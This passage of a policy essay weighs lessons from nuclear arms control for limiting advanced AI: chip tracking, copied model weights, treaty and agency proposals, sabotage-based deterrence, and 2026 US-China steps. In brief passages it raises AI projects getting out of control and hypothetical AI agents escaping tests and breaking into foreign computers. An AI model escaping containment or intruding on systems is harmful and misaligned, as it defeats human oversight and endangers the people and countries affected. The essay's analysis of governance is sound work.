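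Governments controlled the weapons in all the nuclear cases, so those cases cannot show whether limits require state ownership. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 suggests that state ownership is not necessary. Its inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants, and the American chemical industry supported it. But those companies could obey the ban and still sell almost everything they made, whereas a limit on the most advanced AI would restrict the product AI companies most want to sell.

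### Cost, pressure and luck

Some people doubt that treaties did much to limit the number of nuclear powers. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* says the number is small mainly because the great majority of countries weighed the advantages and disadvantages of a bomb and decided against it. According to an extract on the history site Bunk, after India's nuclear test in 1974 the superpowers pressed their allies to give up nuclear ambitions, offering protection in return, and exporting countries listed equipment they would sell only under IAEA inspection. Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, credits a "robust nonproliferation regime".

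These explanations overlap, because the treaty changed countries' incentives. Export rules made a secret programme slower and more expensive, and a country could more easily do without the bomb if inspectors were checking its neighbours. The superpowers also learned from inspections when to apply pressure. In 1992, for instance, IAEA samples suggested that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted. Without that pressure, the treaty would have been weak, as North Korea showed by withdrawing from it in 2003 and building a bomb.

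Nobody could put that sort of pressure on the superpowers themselves. Luck helps explain why they avoided war, but not why they signed agreements. Cost is a better explanation, at least for missile defence. The American system survived a Senate challenge in 1969 only on a tied vote, and the United States closed its one site in 1976, months after it began working. So the 1972 treaty partly restricted something Washington did not much want. The treaty was still useful, because each side could otherwise have built hundreds of extra missiles in case the other went ahead with defences.

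### How far AI meets the conditions

AI has not yet had a shock on the scale of Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe anticipated this difficulty in 2021, noting that a future technology might do no visible harm before governments tried to control it. But waiting for a shock would be a poor plan even if it were safe, because Hiroshima did not produce an agreement in 1946.

Mutual vulnerability is harder to judge. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can be sure of retaliating, and that AI has no obvious such point. If better AI always brings more power, every limit means giving up some power, and neither side reaches a level where it can comfortably stop. But a government that fears losing control of its own AI is vulnerable even when it is ahead. That could give two rivals a reason to accept limits before they are equal, but only if both believe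 in the danger.

There is a moderate gap between the United States and China in AI, and any agreement on limits would have to set how much each country may do. If, for example, American developers could train models with ten units of computing power and Chinese developers with three, a freeze at those levels would keep China behind permanently, as Moscow believed the Baruch Plan would do to the Soviet Union. A ceiling of five units for both would require only the Americans to cut back and would let China catch up. Beijing would probably refuse the freeze, and Washington would probably refuse the ceiling just as firmly. In 1972 negotiators could trade launchers against bombers and warheads. An AI agreement might similarly trade a ceiling on training for access to chips, but each country would first have to decide how much it valued any lead it had.

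A government can pass a law requiring its private companies to obey a treaty. But its expert advisers may be less independent than those of the Cold War, because AI specialists, as McNamara observes, are closer to commercial interests than the scientists who worked on government nuclear programmes.

### Chips, uranium and copied models

Most proposals for checking an AI agreement begin with chips, because inspectors could not count ideas or algorithms. McNamara suggests that governments could track the chips that train AI models much as they track weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. Chips share several properties that made nuclear material controllable.

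| | Nuclear material | Advanced AI chips | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Large, specialised plants | A handful of factories | A large data centre, once |
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight | Yes, by serial number | No, because copies look alike |
| Does a theft leave a gap? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How long does it last? | Thousands of years for plutonium | A few years before better chips replace it | Indefinitely |
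| Can the owner take it back? | Yes | Yes | Not once others have copies |

Chips are easier to control than plutonium in one respect. They age, so a country that depends on imports must keep buying, and its suppliers can stop selling if it breaks the rules. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips is also hard to hide, because it needs more than 100 megawatts of electricity and a lot of cooling equipment, which satellites can see.

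It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. The same data centre can be used to train a dangerous model one week and to answer customers' questions the next. Barnard and colleagues faced this problem in 1946 and preferred to look for plants that should not exist at all. Large AI data centres are lawful and common, so inspectors would have to look for misuse inside them. They might need to read activity records, or governments could require chips to keep a tamper-resistant log of their work. Either method could reveal trade secrets. Hatz reports that Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of nuclear safety cooperation similarly found that more complex safety technologies required more trust between the two sides, because explaining them could expose sensitive information.

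The amount of computing power worth controlling would also keep falling. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use implies that each year developers need only a third as much computing power to train the same model. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 33,000 next year and fewer than 4,000 in three years. An agreement with a fixed ceiling would gradually stop covering the models it was meant to cover. Negotiators could lower the ceiling every year, but each reduction would affect more companies and more ordinary uses. The minimum amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has also fallen since 1945, but much more slowly.

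A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. IAEA inspectors can detect a theft of plutonium because less is left behind, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so an audit finds nothing missing. The copy can run on far fewer chips than it took to train the model. Chip controls can therefore slow the making of new models, but inspectors can't use them to determine who already has an old one. An agreement on chips would also need strict rules on securing and publishing models.

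### Treaties and agencies for AI

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed a treaty that would offer access to powerful chips much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers access to civilian nuclear technology. According to the Foreign Affairs essay that Minval published in Russian, only countries with sufficiently developed domestic AI regulation could have the chips. A government that wanted them would have a reason to regulate its companies, and its neighbours would have some assurance that it was doing so.

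Such a treaty might work well for countries that have to import their chips. China is a harder case, because it is learning to make its own and would want a say in whose regulation counted as sufficient. If the United States and its allies decided, China could object much as the Soviet Union did in 1946. The nuclear version similarly restrained countries without the bomb far more than it restrained the superpowers, which needed separate agreements with each other.

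Other proposals start with an international agency. Horowitz and Kahn report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, cited the IAEA as a guide for an AI institution, as Altman had. But the IAEA, which began work in 1957, had little authority over most countries until the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. An AI agency without a treaty could study risks and write standards, but could inspect only where governments invited it. The Federation of American Scientists recommends smaller steps, such as regular talks and systems for reporting incidents, rather than assuming that the nuclear rules can easily be adapted for AI.

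A bolder option is international control on the scale of the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal plan. Emery-Xu and several co-authors argued in 2024, according to Hatz, that new technologies may need control on this scale. Under a strict version for AI, only an international body could train models above a certain size, and any other training run of that size would be a violation, whatever its purpose. This would make inspection simpler, though inspectors would still have to tell training from other work in privately owned data centres. The politics would be far harder than in 1946, when there was almost no civilian nuclear industry to take over. An international body today would have to take the most valuable work away from companies that have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in it.

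In a 2025 RAND study summarised by Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues draw more cautious lessons. They blame the Baruch Plan's failure on its unequal terms, and warn that rivals will see any AI plan that locks in one country's advantage as unfair. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop the bomb spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what "AI stability" means and see a benefit in mutual restraint.

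Their point about vulnerability fits the record, but their point about fairness needs a qualification. The Non-Proliferation Treaty openly locked in the advantage of five countries, and nearly every other country joined it. Most of them had no bomb programme to give up, and they got something in return. The Soviet Union in 1946, by contrast, was only three years from a bomb of its own. Countries seem willing to accept an unequal bargain if they could not easily win the race or do not want to enter it, but a serious competitor, as China is in AI, seems unwilling to.

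### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to restrain each other even without an agreement. Their theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), works as follows:

1. One country tries to build AI that would let it dominate the others, most likely by having AI systems improve themselves.
2. Its rivals regard this as a threat to their survival. If the project succeeds they lose their independence, and if it gets out of control everyone may suffer.
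3. The rivals learn about the project through spies, hackers and satellites.
4. They sabotage it. They might begin by secretly corrupting the training run, then openly attack the data centre's power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb it.
5. The first country knows all this, so it does not try.

Since every leading country can sabotage the others' AI projects, the result is a standoff. Hendrycks and his co-authors think something like it already exists, because data centres are easy to damage and no major power would let a rival achieve dominance. They compare it to mutual assured destruction, but sabotage mainly threatens the AI project rather than a country's cities.

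That difference makes the threat weaker than the nuclear one. Suppose a bid for dominance requires spending 1 and is worth 10 if it succeeds. If rivals can only stop it, the bid is worth trying unless they have more than a 90 per cent chance of doing so. If the bid instead risked nuclear retaliation that would mean a loss of 1,000, even a 1 per cent chance of retaliation would deter it. Sabotage must therefore be very reliable to deter a bid, unless it could also lead to a war that both sides fear.

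There are good reasons to doubt that it would be reliable. Rivals may not notice the decisive project, especially if it depends more on a clever new method than on a larger data centre. They may notice too late if self-improving AI advances within weeks. A developer can keep copies of its model in several places, so destroying one data centre might delay it by only a few months. And no clear line separates a dangerous project from an ordinary one, so a government might attack a harmless project.

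Hendrycks and his co-authors answer some of these doubts with proposals to make the standoff more stable. They say countries should announce in advance which projects they would attack and how they would escalate, so that a small act of sabotage is less likely to start a war by mistake. Countries should also build the largest data centres far from cities, as governments did with missile silos, and let rivals check that no bid for dominance is under way, possibly through inspections by AI systems that keep commercial secrets. On detection, Hendrycks and his co-authors can point out that a bid for dominance needs huge data centres and a large staff, which give spies many sources of evidence.

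These measures would help, but they bring back the problems of an agreement, because rivals would have to define a dangerous project and let each other check for one. The idea also conflicts with another proposal in Hatz's review that applies nuclear deterrence to AI. Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that rival AI powers could coexist if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its AI infrastructure. A credible threat of this kind would protect the data centres that Hendrycks and his co-authors want rivals to be able to attack.

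The nuclear record offers only modest evidence that sabotage can hold back a rival. American leaders considered attacking the Soviet bomb programme and decided against it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret programme. When governments have attacked nuclear programmes, their targets have mostly been weaker countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States and China both can, so each has a strong reason to hesitate before bombing the other's data centres, and covert cyberattacks are the more likely form of sabotage.

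### The accord and the dialogue of 2026

Governments took two early steps in September 2026, one with companies and one with each other. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for AI safety, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A rival government would learn little from it, since the auditors answer to the companies they audit.

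A few days earlier, after Trump met Xi Jinping, Washington had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Beijing called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The announcement is more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed in June 1963 to set up than the test ban that followed less than two months later. A hotline lets each side explain an accident before the other takes it for an attack, but it sets no limits. AI agents that escape from tests and break into computers abroad could easily cause such a misunderstanding.

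The superpowers' nuclear weapons belonged to their armed forces, so each government could expect to hear quickly if something went wrong. American officials can warn Beijing about an escaped AI system only after the company responsible has told them, and a voluntary accord does not require the company to do so. A law requiring companies to report serious incidents immediately would make the channel for warnings between the two governments more useful, and either country could pass one without losing ground to the other.
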